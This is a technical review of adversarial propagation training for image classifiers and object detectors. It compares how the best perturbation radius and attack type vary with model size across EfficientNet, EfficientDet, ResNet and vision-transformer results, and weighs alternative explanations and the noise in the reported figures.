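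### Accuracy by radius and size

Xie and colleagues trained all their EfficientNets with AutoAugment, a fixed set of random rotations, shears and other changes to the images. Their table of radii has no row for vanilla training, but a separate comparison of augmentation methods supplies the missing figures. For B0, it gives 76.8% with light augmentation and a gain of 0.5 points from AutoAugment, so vanilla training reaches 77.3%. The same addition for B3, B5 and B7 agrees with the vanilla figures that Xie and colleagues report elsewhere. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet in per cent:

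| Network | Vanilla | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| B1 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| B2 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| B4 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

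B0's accuracy falls with every increase in the radius, from 77.6% to 77.1%, while B7's rises slightly, from 85.0% to 85.2%. B5 scores 84.3% at all four radii. At ε = 4, B7 is 0.7 points above vanilla training, B1 and B2 match it, and B0 is the only size that AdvProp makes worse, by 0.2 points.

The best radii for the smallest and largest networks may lie outside the range tested. B0 might do better below ε = 1, and B7 rose to 85.3% at ε = 6 with seven steps. B7 has about 12 times as many parameters as B0, so the rule of thumb from the law of robustness would give it about 3.5 times the radius. The ratio of their best radii in the table is close to that, at least 4, but the rule concerns robustness to attack, and its derivation does not cover accuracy on clean images.

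### The cost of one shared radius

A developer could train all eight model sizes at a single radius and accept a small loss of accuracy at some sizes. The figures below, calculated from the table, show that loss in percentage points. The averages weight each size equally.

| Radius | Average gain over vanilla | Smallest gain over vanilla | Largest loss against a size's best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
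| ε = 1 for all | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ε = 2 for all | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ε = 3 for all | 0.31 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ε = 4 for all | 0.26 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best for each size | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A shared radius of ε = 1 beats vanilla training at every size and is never more than 0.2 points below the best result. A shared radius of ε = 4 lowers B0's accuracy by half a point. Choosing the radius separately for each size improves accuracy over ε = 1 by less than 0.1 points on average.

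The smallest radius also takes the least compute in this experiment, because it uses the fewest attack steps. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) calculate that AdvProp with K attack steps takes K + 2 times as much compute as vanilla training. Training on the clean images takes one forward and backward pass, generating the attack takes K, and training on the attacked images takes one more. Training at ε = 1 therefore takes 3 times as much compute as vanilla training, and training at ε = 4 takes 7 times as much. Trying all four radii at one model size takes 21 times as much.

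Using ε = 1 for B0 to B2 and ε = 4 for B3 to B7 is a crude rule, but it would capture most of the benefit of tuning. The average gain is 0.40 points, and only B3 falls short of its best accuracy, by 0.1 points. However, this rule was easy to find after the results were known, and the boundary might lie elsewhere in another model family.

### How reliable the differences are

Xie and colleagues report one accuracy for each combination of radius and size, without repeated runs. *EfficientNetV2* (Tan and Le, 2021) gives an idea of the random variation. Tan and Le trained a network from a related family on ImageNet three times under each of nine settings, and the standard deviations in accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 points.

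If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The 0.5-point drop for B0 is more than three times that, but the 0.2-point rise for B7 could easily be chance. Averaging over several sizes reduces the noise. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 4 lowers accuracy by an average of 0.37 points for B0 to B2 and raises it by 0.13 points for B5 to B7. The two changes differ by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it could explain many of the individual differences.

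The benefit of tuning the radius is harder to distinguish from noise. Tuning it separately for each model size improves accuracy by about 0.1 points over a shared radius of 1. The best of four runs would beat a typical run by about that much even if the radius had no effect. Xie and colleagues also chose the best radius on the same validation images they used to report accuracy, so the reported accuracies aren't corrected for picking the best run.

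The comparison also mixes the effect of the radius with that of the number of attack steps, and later experiments show that the steps can matter as much. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) kept the radius at 6/255 and varied the steps from one to five. They trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, using an attack that changes blocks of pixels as well as single ones. Accuracy was 79.5% with one step, 80.2% with three and 80.1% with five, a wider range than the four radii produced for any EfficientNet.

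Using fewer attack steps in training can also give higher ImageNet accuracy. When Mei and colleagues repeated AdvProp with ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, accuracy was 76.2% with vanilla training, 77.0% with a five-step attack and 77.5% with a one-step attack. Small EfficientNets also do better with weak attacks. On ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with blur, noise and other corruptions, the five-step attack gave the better result. Choosing an attack strength therefore involves a tradeoff between accuracy on uncorrupted and corrupted images, even when nobody intends to attack the network.

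### Do clean and adversarial images conflict?

Xie and colleagues offer two connected explanations. Small networks may lack the capacity to learn anything useful from strong adversarial images. Adversarial and clean images may also come from different distributions, which a large network can reconcile more easily.

The paper's main evidence comes from removing the auxiliary layers, so that clean and adversarial images share one set. At ε = 4, this lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for B0, about 0.5 points for B1 through B5, 0.3 for B6 and 0.1 for B7. With shared layers, B0 is about 1.1 points below vanilla training, a loss several times larger than with the auxiliary layers, while B7 is still 0.6 points above vanilla training.

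Larger models also have an advantage when training uses adversarial and clean images in separate phases. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained on adversarial images alone for 175 passes through the data and then switched to clean images. B3 reached 81.5%, 0.2 points below vanilla training, and B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above it.

Xie and colleagues measured the mismatch directly by taking networks trained with AdvProp at ε = 4 and classifying clean images with each set of normalisation layers in turn. Accuracy was higher with the main layers by 3.4 points in B0, 3.2 in B3, 2.2 in B5 and 1.9 in B7. They conclude that large networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly. But large networks also make fewer mistakes overall, which leaves less room for a gap. Switching to the auxiliary layers increased the number of errors by about 15% in B0, 18% in B3 and 13% in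 B7, so by that measure the mismatch hardly depends on size.

Residual networks behaved differently with shared layers. The changes below are relative to vanilla training, with the same five-step attack at ε = 4:

| Network | Vanilla | Shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

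ResNet-152 has roughly as many parameters as B7, but with shared layers it lost 2 points while B7 gained 0.6. So parameter count alone does not determine whether a network can handle both kinds of image. With AdvProp, all four residual networks gained accuracy at a radius of 4, and the deeper ones gained more.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the auxiliary layers contribute. The layers separate two things at once, the statistics μ and σ and the affine parameters γ and β, so the researchers separated each pair on its own. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

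| What is separate | Clean accuracy, clean branch | Robust accuracy, adversarial branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 7.0% |
| Statistics only | 89.2% | 43.0% |
| Affine parameters only | 94.7% | 44.6% |
| Both | 94.9% | 46.2% |

Nearly all of the benefit to clean accuracy came from separate affine parameters, and little came from separate statistics. This is a serious problem for the original explanation, which is based on poor estimates of the mean and variance. Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier evidence that the statistics differ. Xie and Yuille had compared statistics from layers with different affine parameters, which themselves alter the signals that reach later layers. With the same affine parameters, the statistics of clean and adversarial images were close, and the gap was about as large as that produced by random noise of equal size.

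Zhang and colleagues propose that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs some separate parameters for each. This fits the results for B0, since a small network has fewer parameters to divide between the tasks. However, they tested only one network size, and their radii of 8/255 and 16/255 were larger than any in the EfficientNet table, so their experiments do not show how the conflict between the tasks changes with network size.

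Experiments with ordinary augmentation are also evidence against mismatched distributions being the main problem. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020), by Amil Merchant, Barret Zoph and Ekin Cubuk, reports that using separate batch normalization layers for weakly and strongly augmented images helped on both CIFAR datasets and on ImageNet, but using separate layers for unaltered and augmented images did not help. If mismatch were the main problem, one would expect separating the least similar images to help most.

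Xie and colleagues also tried a finer separation, with one set of layers for images without AutoAugment, a second for images with it and a third for adversarial images. This raised B0's best accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% but did not change B6's or B7's. The result fits the mismatch explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the finer method makes B0's training less demanding overall by adding lightly altered images.

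### Do large models simply need more regularisation?

Large networks overfit more easily than small ones, so they usually benefit from stronger regularisation. According to Tan and Le, for example, EfficientNet-B7 uses more dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and stronger augmentation than B0. If adversarial images act as another regulariser, the best radius should also rise with model size. B0 would then do badly at ε = 4 because AutoAugment already provides most of the regularisation it needs.

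This explanation overlaps with that of Xie and colleagues, who describe AdvProp as a way to prevent overfitting. Training without AutoAugment could distinguish the two. AdvProp at ε = 4 should then become useful for B0 if the problem is too much total regularisation, but not if B0 simply cannot learn from images at that radius.

In Xie and colleagues' comparison of augmentation methods, AdvProp at ε = 4 raised B0's accuracy from 76.8% to 77.1% with light augmentation but lowered it from 77.3% to 77.1% with AutoAugment. B7 gained 0.9 points with light augmentation and 0.7 with AutoAugment. A network as small as B0 can therefore benefit from this radius, depending on the rest of the training recipe, though the differences for B0 are small enough to need confirmation.

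The effect is larger in vision transformers. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny transformer, ViT-Ti/16, with two strengths of RandAugment, which applies random transformations of a chosen magnitude. They also trained a much larger one, ViT-B/16, with their standard augmentation. The pixel attack used five steps and a radius of 4/255, like the strongest attack in the EfficientNet table.

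| Network | Augmentation | No attack | Pixel attack | Pyramid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | Magnitude 0.1 | 63.6% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | Magnitude 0.4 | 64.3% | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 79.9% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The same pixel attack on the same small network raised accuracy by 1.1 points with weak augmentation and lowered it by 1.5 points with stronger augmentation, so the network's capacity alone does not determine whether a radius of 4/255 is too large. Herrmann and colleagues recommend choosing the augmentation separately for adversarial training, because the setting that suits ordinary training may be too strong.

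Capacity still matters, because strong augmentation and strong attacks both make the training images harder to fit, and a small network reaches the limit of what it can fit sooner. On this reading, the two explanations describe the same limit. Training accuracy would help to show whether B0 reaches it at ε = 4, but Xie and colleagues report only validation accuracy. Retuning the augmentation for B0 at each radius would be a more direct test. If B0's best radius then rose to that of B7, most of the apparent effect of size would come from using one augmentation policy for every network.

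Chiang and colleagues found the same interaction with an intermediate transformer, ViT-S/16. The pyramid attack of Herrmann and colleagues added up to 1.9 points to a baseline of 72.9% with weak augmentation, but at most 0.35 points to a baseline of 79.9% with strong augmentation. The best number of attack steps also fell from four to three, although neighbouring step counts gave similar results.

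Ordinary augmentation can also reduce accuracy when a network has trouble fitting the data. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), RandAugment raised accuracy from 64.8% to 74.2% on CIFAR-100, a small dataset, but lowered it from 69.5% to 68.9% on the much larger ImageNet. All five augmentation methods in that comparison lowered accuracy on ImageNet. B0's drop in accuracy at ε = 4 may therefore have little to do with the images being adversarial.

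More training data should also reduce the need for regularisation. Herrmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 separately on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times larger, and then continued training on clean images at a higher resolution. With the larger dataset, the gain from the pixel attack fell from 0.8 points to 0.4, and the gain from the pyramid attack fell from 1.8 points to 0.9. The regularisation explanation predicts this drop, but the final resolution also differed between the two experiments.

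Some of the usual meanings of regularisation do not fit, however. Random pixel noise lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 79.9% to 79.7%, so the benefit depends on the direction of the changes as well as their size. Another common account is that regularisers lead training to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. But when Chiang and colleagues plotted the loss around their trained networks, the network trained with the pyramid attack was at a sharper minimum than the one from vanilla training, even though it was more accurate.

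### Large changes that help small networks

The pyramid attack complicates the idea that a small network needs a small radius. It adds together changes at three scales: single pixels, blocks 16 pixels wide and blocks 32 pixels wide. All the pixels in a block move by the same amount in each colour channel. If δₛ is the change at scale s, the attacked image is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

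where ε is 6/255 and the multipliers mₛ are 1, 10 and 20, from the finest scale to the coarsest. The attack may therefore move a single pixel by up to 6 levels, a small block by 60 and a large block by 120. Together they allow a change of 186 levels out of 255.

Training with this attack made ViT-Ti/16 more accurate at both strengths of augmentation, although training with a pixel attack limited to 4 levels made it less accurate in one case. The max norm evidently does not measure how hard an image is for a small network. Herrmann and colleagues explain that changing a whole block resembles a change in brightness, which leaves the object recognisable, while large independent changes to pixels can make it unrecognisable. Whether a radius is too large for a small model therefore depends on the kind of attack.

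Chiang and colleagues varied the radius of a cheaper version of the pyramid attack, which learns one pattern of changes and adds it to every image. With ViT-S/16 and strong augmentation, accuracy was above the baseline of 79.8% at every radius from 2/255 to 12/255:

| Radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.9% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 80.0% |

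Chiang and colleagues describe this as a curve that rises to 8/255 and then falls. The pattern is less clear on ImageNet-V2, a second test set, where the gain was 0.4 points at both 8/255 and 12/255 but only about 0.1 at the other four radii, including 10/255. A wide range of radii seems to work about equally well for this network. When the researchers removed the block structure and kept only the pixel changes, accuracy fell slightly below the baseline at every radius they report.

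The effect of adversarial training also depends on the type of network. In the experiments of Herrmann and colleagues, the pixel attack at 4/255 raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 77.4%, with separate normalisation layers. It lowered the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, from 78.3% to 77.2%, while the pyramid attack raised it to 79.3%. Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, but a related problem arose with dropout. The pixel attack reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 to 79.4% when Herrmann and colleagues applied dropout only to the clean images, but raised it to 80.4% when they dropped the same units for the clean and adversarial versions of an image.

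### Image resolution as a confound

EfficientNet's images grow from 224 pixels square for B0 to 600 for B7, so the table of radii and sizes is also a table of radii and resolutions. Tan and Le showed that resolution alone can change how much augmentation a network needs. They trained a single network at three image sizes with three magnitudes of RandAugment:

| RandAugment magnitude | 128 pixels | 192 pixels | 300 pixels |
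|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 81.5% | 83.2% |

The best augmentation magnitude rose from 5 to 10 to 15 as the images grew, although the number of weights stayed the same. Tan and Le explain that larger images lead to more computation, which gives the network more effective capacity and makes it more likely to overfit. If the radius behaves like augmentation magnitude, B7 could do best at ε = 4 partly because its images are larger. Training B0 on larger images, or B7 on smaller ones, at each of the four radii would separate the effect of image size from that of model size.

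Standard training uses the same image size for residual networks of every depth, so resolution cannot explain why AdvProp's gain at ε = 4 rose from 0.4 points for ResNet-50 to 0.8 for ResNet-152 and ResNet-200. However, a difference of 0.4 points between single runs is only moderately strong evidence that the gain grows with depth.

At a radius of 1, the gain did not grow with depth. Mei and colleagues developed a version of AdvProp that attacks only a fifth of the images, uses one attack step and needs no more compute than vanilla training. It added 0.3 points for ResNet-50, nothing for ResNet-101 and 0.3 points for ResNet-152. Together with Xie and colleagues' results at ε = 4, this suggests that depth matters more at larger radii even when the resolution is fixed. However, the two experiments also differ in the share of adversarial images and in the attack's goal, since Mei and colleagues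 replaced AdvProp's targeted attack with a non-targeted one. A cleaner comparison would use residual networks of several depths, each trained at several radii with everything else the same.

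## Object detector accuracy at different radii and model sizes

Small object detectors also did best with weaker attacks than large ones did. Chen and colleagues trained EfficientDet D0 to D5 with Det-AdvProp, their version of AdvProp for detectors, at radii of 1, 2 and 3. They normally used one attack step at every radius, so their comparison does not confound radius with step count as the ImageNet results do. However, a detector has two training losses that an attack can raise, and for some model sizes the choice of attack mattered more than the radius.

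### Two losses and two attacks

EfficientDet is a one-stage detector, which finds and labels objects in a single pass. It covers the image with a fixed set of overlapping boxes, called anchors. For each anchor it predicts the class of any object there and the four coordinates of a box that fits the object. The training loss adds up the errors of both kinds:

$$L_{det} = L_{cls} + w\,L_{loc}$$

The classification loss, $L_{cls}$, is high when the detector gives objects the wrong class, and the localisation loss, $L_{loc}$, is high when it places boxes badly. The weight w balances the two.

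Chen and colleagues found that training a detector on images perturbed to raise its total loss worked no better than training on attacks against classification alone. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, which Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang had described in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019). The gradients of the classification and localization losses differ in size and often in direction, so they can partly cancel when added.

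A made-up image of two pixels shows how this happens. Suppose that raising the first pixel by one level increases the classification loss by 3 and lowers the localisation loss by 1. Raising the second pixel lowers the classification loss by 1 and increases the localisation loss by 2. With w = 1 and a radius of one level, FGSM has these effects:

| Loss attacked | First pixel | Second pixel | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Total loss |
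|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | up | down | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Localisation | down | up | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Total | up | up | +2 | +1 | +3 |

The attack on the total loss does only half as much damage to classification as the attack aimed at it. Det-AdvProp therefore makes both single-loss images, $x_{cls}$ and $x_{loc}$, and keeps the one with the higher total loss:

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x' \in \{x_{cls},\,x_{loc}\}}{\arg\max}\; L_{det}(x')$$

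In the example it would keep the image from the classification attack. Chen and colleagues took this "max-max" rule from Zhang and Wang.

The example also raises a doubt about their explanation. They call images made by attacking the total loss weak, but that attack raised the total loss by 3, while the image that Det-AdvProp would keep raised it by only 1. When the radius is small enough for the losses to be almost linear, attacking the total loss always raises it at least as much as attacking one task's loss, because FGSM then finds the largest possible increase in whatever loss it attacks. If the max-max rule helps, it may be because it does more damage to one task at a time.

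Chen and colleagues compared the options on the three largest detectors, using non-targeted attacks at ε = 1. The table gives mAP on unaltered COCO images:

| Adversarial images used in training | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla training) | 46.8 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Attack on localisation loss | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Attack on classification loss | 47.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Attack on total loss | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
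| Both single-loss images, each with its own normalisation layers | 46.7 | 49.2 | 51.3 |
| The single-loss image with the higher total loss | 47.6 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

The max-max rule did best at every model size, but its lead over attacking classification alone shrank from 0.4 at D3 to 0.1 at D5. Training on both adversarial images removed the gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that two sets of adversarial images regularise the detector too strongly, so it underfits the clean ones.

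### How Det-AdvProp trains a detector

Det-AdvProp changes how AdvProp makes adversarial images. For each batch, it uses the auxiliary normalisation layers to attack the two losses separately, then applies the max-max rule to each image. The other steps are the same as in AdvProp, except that the detector's total loss replaces the classifier's loss. As in AdvProp, the finished model keeps only the main normalisation layers.

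Chen and colleagues trained detectors on COCO's 118,000 training images for 300 passes and measured mAP on its 5,000 validation images. All model sizes used the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. The only other augmentations were horizontal flipping and random jitter. The attack was FGSM from a random starting point. Multi-step attacks gave almost the same results, probably because the radii were small.

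The detectors started from classifiers already trained on ImageNet, so adversarial training could be limited to the classifier, which takes less compute. Chen and colleagues tried this with D2 and D5, training the classifier with AdvProp and then the detector on clean images as usual. The AdvProp classifier for D5 was 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one, but the detectors built on AdvProp classifiers were no better than the others and sometimes worse. Training on COCO had removed the benefit, which is why Det-AdvProp uses adversarial images at that stage.

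### mAP at each radius

The mAP scores in the table below come from Chen and colleagues and are for targeted attacks. A radius of ε = 0 means vanilla training. The parameter counts and image widths come from *Keras EfficientDet*, a version of the detectors for the Keras software library.

| Detector | Parameters | Image width (pixels) | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
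| D0 | 3.9 million | 512 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| D1 | 6.6 million | 640 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| D2 | 8.1 million | 768 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 43.4 |
| D3 | 12.0 million | 896 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| D4 | 20.7 million | 1,024 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| D5 | 33.7 million | 1,280 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.6 |

D0, D1 and D2 did best at ε = 1. At ε = 2, D0 and D1 fell below vanilla training and D2 matched it. D4 and D5 did best at ε = 2. Chen and colleagues say D3 did too, but its scores at ε = 1 and ε = 2 are equal. No detector did best at ε = 3, although the three largest still beat vanilla training there.

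The best radius changes at about the same model size as in the EfficientNet family, where B0 to B2 did best at ε = 1 and B3 did slightly better at 2 or 3. This may be because each detector uses the EfficientNet of the same number as its backbone, which extracts features from the image. However, the detectors seem less tolerant of larger radii. B7 was still improving at ε = 4, but even D5 had stopped improving by ε = 3.

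### The cost of one radius for all six detectors

The following figures, calculated from the table of radii, show how much mAP a developer would lose by using one radius for the whole family:

| Radius | Average gain over vanilla | Smallest gain over vanilla | Largest loss against a size's best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 for all | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ε = 2 for all | 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| ε = 3 for all | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
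| Best for each size | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A perturbation radius of ε = 1 improves every detector. Only D4 and D5 would do better at another radius, by 0.1 and 0.2 mAP, so tuning the radius for each size would add only 0.05 mAP on average. Using ε = 2 for all sizes lowers D0 and D1 by half a point each compared with ε = 1, and the average gain is less than half as large.

Tuning the radius on D5 and reusing it for the smaller detectors would therefore lose more accuracy than tuning it on D0 and reusing it for the larger ones. The same was true of the EfficientNets, for which a shared radius of 1 was also a safe choice. With detectors, however, the smaller radius saves no computation, because the attack takes one step at any radius. Chen and colleagues estimate that Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as vanilla training, so testing three radii at one model size would take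 about nine times as much as one vanilla training run.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, and most of the differences between radii are small enough to be due to chance. The small-object scores in their main comparison suggest that some results are noisy, since Det-AdvProp changed them by +0.8, −0.6, +1.9, +0.4, −0.6 and +0.3 from D0 to D5, with no visible relation to model size. Overall mAP should vary less because it covers objects of every size, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two runs is still weak evidence of a real effect.

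The evidence that detector size influences the effect of a larger radius is stronger than the evidence for any one detector's best radius. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 2 changed mAP by −0.5, −0.5, −0.3, 0, +0.1 and +0.2, from the smallest detector to the largest. If size made no difference, every order of these changes would be equally likely. Two of the changes are equal, so there are 360 distinguishable orders, and only one of them never decreases as size increases. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even without an estimate of the noise.

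Resolution is a possible confound here too, because *EfficientDet* (Tan, Pang and Le, 2019) increases input resolution along with model size, much as EfficientNet does. D5 has about 8.6 times as many parameters as D0 and receives 6.25 times as many pixels.

The rule of thumb from the law of robustness does not cover clean accuracy, but it gives a rough estimate of how much D5's extra pixels could matter. It predicts a radius for D5 about 2.9 times that of D0 if only the parameter count changes, but only about 1.2 times if the extra pixels also count as extra input dimensions. The best radii in the table differ by a factor of 2, but the tested values are too far apart to show which prediction is closer.

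The meaning of ε = 1 is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe radii of up to 3/255, and they scale the images to a range from −1 to 1 before attacking them. Because that range is two units wide, a change of 1/255 on it is only half a level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the training program applies ε = 1 as 1/255 after scaling, the three radii are half a level, one level and one and a half levels. If it first adjusts the radius to the new range, they are one, two and three levels. The released code should show which is correct.

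The scaling affects comparisons with classifiers but not those between D0 and D5, because all the detectors use the same scaling. If the true radii are half the stated ones, D0 falls below vanilla training at a radius of one level, where B0 did best. Anyone who copies the setting into another program could also end up with twice or half the intended radius.

### Targeted and non-targeted attacks at the same radius

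The targeted attack in the table of radii draws a random wrong label for every anchor, including those covering only background. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that changes labels only for anchors covering objects. Training on that attack gave almost the same mAP as vanilla training, even at ε = 5, whereas ε = 2 was enough to make D0 and D1 worse when the attack included background anchors. The larger radius had less effect because the attack targeted only object anchors. Chen and colleagues suggest that object anchors are too few to matter much, and that images in which background looks like an object contain useful features.

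A non-targeted attack, which raises both training losses, is stronger than the targeted attack on all anchors. Chen and colleagues compared the two at ε = 1, measuring mAP on clean COCO images and on COCO-C, a copy of the validation set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity.

| Detector | Clean, vanilla | Clean, targeted | Clean, non-targeted | COCO-C, vanilla | COCO-C, targeted | COCO-C, non-targeted |
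|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| D1 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| D5 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 33.7 |

Compared with vanilla training, training with the non-targeted attack lowered mAP on clean images by 0.1 to 0.3 for D0, D1 and D2, and raised it by 0.5 to 0.8 for D3, D4 and D5. The change from a loss to a gain again occurs between D2 and D3, although the radius is the same for all six models.

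Choosing the kind of attack for each model size improves accuracy more than choosing the radius. Training the three small detectors with targeted attacks and the three large ones with non-targeted attacks, all at ε = 1, gave an average gain of 0.47 mAP over vanilla training. Using only targeted attacks, with the best radius for each size, gave an average gain of 0.37 mAP. For D3, D4 and D5, the non-targeted attack at ε = 1 gave higher mAP than the targeted attack at every radius tested.

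These results don't show which combination of radius and attack type is best. Chen and colleagues varied the radius only for targeted attacks, because non-targeted ones already hurt the small detectors at ε = 1. D5 might do better still with a non-targeted attack at ε = 2, and D0 might benefit from one at a radius below 1. A detector's best radius therefore means little unless the attack type is also given.

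Attacks with the same radius may also differ in strength because some detectors are harder to fool. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), fooling a larger detector took more attack steps, roughly in proportion to its size, and left more visible changes in the image. If this also holds during training, an attack at ε = 1 is weaker against D5 than against D0, and D5 needs a larger radius for an equally difficult attack. However, the experiment attacked detectors that were already trained and did not train any on the attacked images.

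### Gains on corrupted images

Adversarial training with either kind of attack improved every detector's accuracy on corrupted images, including the small detectors that lost accuracy on clean images. For example, D1 trained with non-targeted attacks lost 0.1 mAP on clean images but gained 1.7 mAP on COCO-C.

The choice between targeted and non-targeted attacks involves a trade-off between clean and COCO-C accuracy only for D1 and D2. Compared with targeted attacks, non-targeted attacks lowered clean mAP by 0.4 for both detectors but raised COCO-C mAP by 0.5 for D1 and 0.4 for D2. For the three larger detectors, non-targeted attacks gave higher mAP on both sets of images. For D0, they gave lower mAP on both, though the difference on COCO-C was only 0.1.

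Chen and colleagues also report each detector's mAP on corrupted images as a percentage of its clean mAP. By that measure, D0 scored higher when trained with non-targeted attacks (65.0%) than with targeted ones (64.0%), even though its mAP was lower on both clean and corrupted images. The percentage rose because clean mAP fell proportionally more. Kurakin and colleagues used a similar ratio for classifiers, and it has the same weakness, since it can rise even when accuracy falls on both clean and adversarial images.

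The gains on COCO-C tended to grow with the severity of the corruption. They were largest for random noise, with a gain of 4.4 mAP for Gaussian noise. Larger gains on noise are plausible because noise and FGSM both change pixels independently, though only FGSM changes them in a chosen direction. The detectors also improved on PASCAL VOC, which they were not trained on and which has 20 classes and objects placed differently than in COCO. When each model size was trained with the type of attack that gave it the best clean mAP, the gain on PASCAL VOC was 0.2 to 0.4 mAP for D0 to D2 and 0.5 to 0.8 mAP for D3 to D5.

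The radius can also vary within an image. Chen and colleagues tried a larger radius for pixels inside objects than for the background. This slightly improved results on COCO-C and made little difference on clean images.

### Is the size effect specific to adversarial images?

If large detectors gain more from adversarial images because they overfit more, they should also gain more from other ways of reducing overfitting. Results for the detector version of AutoAugment, which includes moving boxes, fit this pattern, though the differences are tiny. Used alone, it changed clean mAP by +0.1, −0.1 and 0 for D0, D1 and D2, and by +0.2 for each of D3, D4 and D5.

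Starting without ImageNet pre-training gives a stronger test. The detectors then have to learn everything from the much smaller COCO dataset, so they should need more regularisation. The network and its capacity stay the same. Chen and colleagues found these gains in clean mAP from Det-AdvProp:

| Starting point | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained classifier | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
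| Random weights | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Det-AdvProp improved D2 six times as much when training started from random weights as when it started from a pre-trained classifier. A detector of this size can evidently learn a good deal from adversarial images when it has more to gain from them. Size still matters among the smallest detectors, because D0 gained only 0.5 even from random weights. The gain no longer grew with size from D3 upwards. Det-AdvProp was not a substitute for pre-training. D5 reached 48.2 mAP with Det-AdvProp from random weights, but 51.3 with vanilla training from a pre-trained classifier.

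These experiments used ε = 1, so they show that the benefit changes at that radius, but not whether the best radius changes. If overfitting determines the best radius, D2 should tolerate ε = 2 or 3 better when it starts from random weights.

The amount of training data had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues trained D3 to find one class of object at a time. Det-AdvProp raised mAP by 3.3 for doughnuts (1,585 training images), 0.6 for trucks (6,377) and 0.3 for people (66,808). AutoAugment lowered mAP for all three classes, by as much as 2.6 for trucks, so a shortage of data evidently does not make every kind of augmentation useful. Chen and colleagues think AutoAugment failed because its designers chose its image changes for all 80 COCO classes together.

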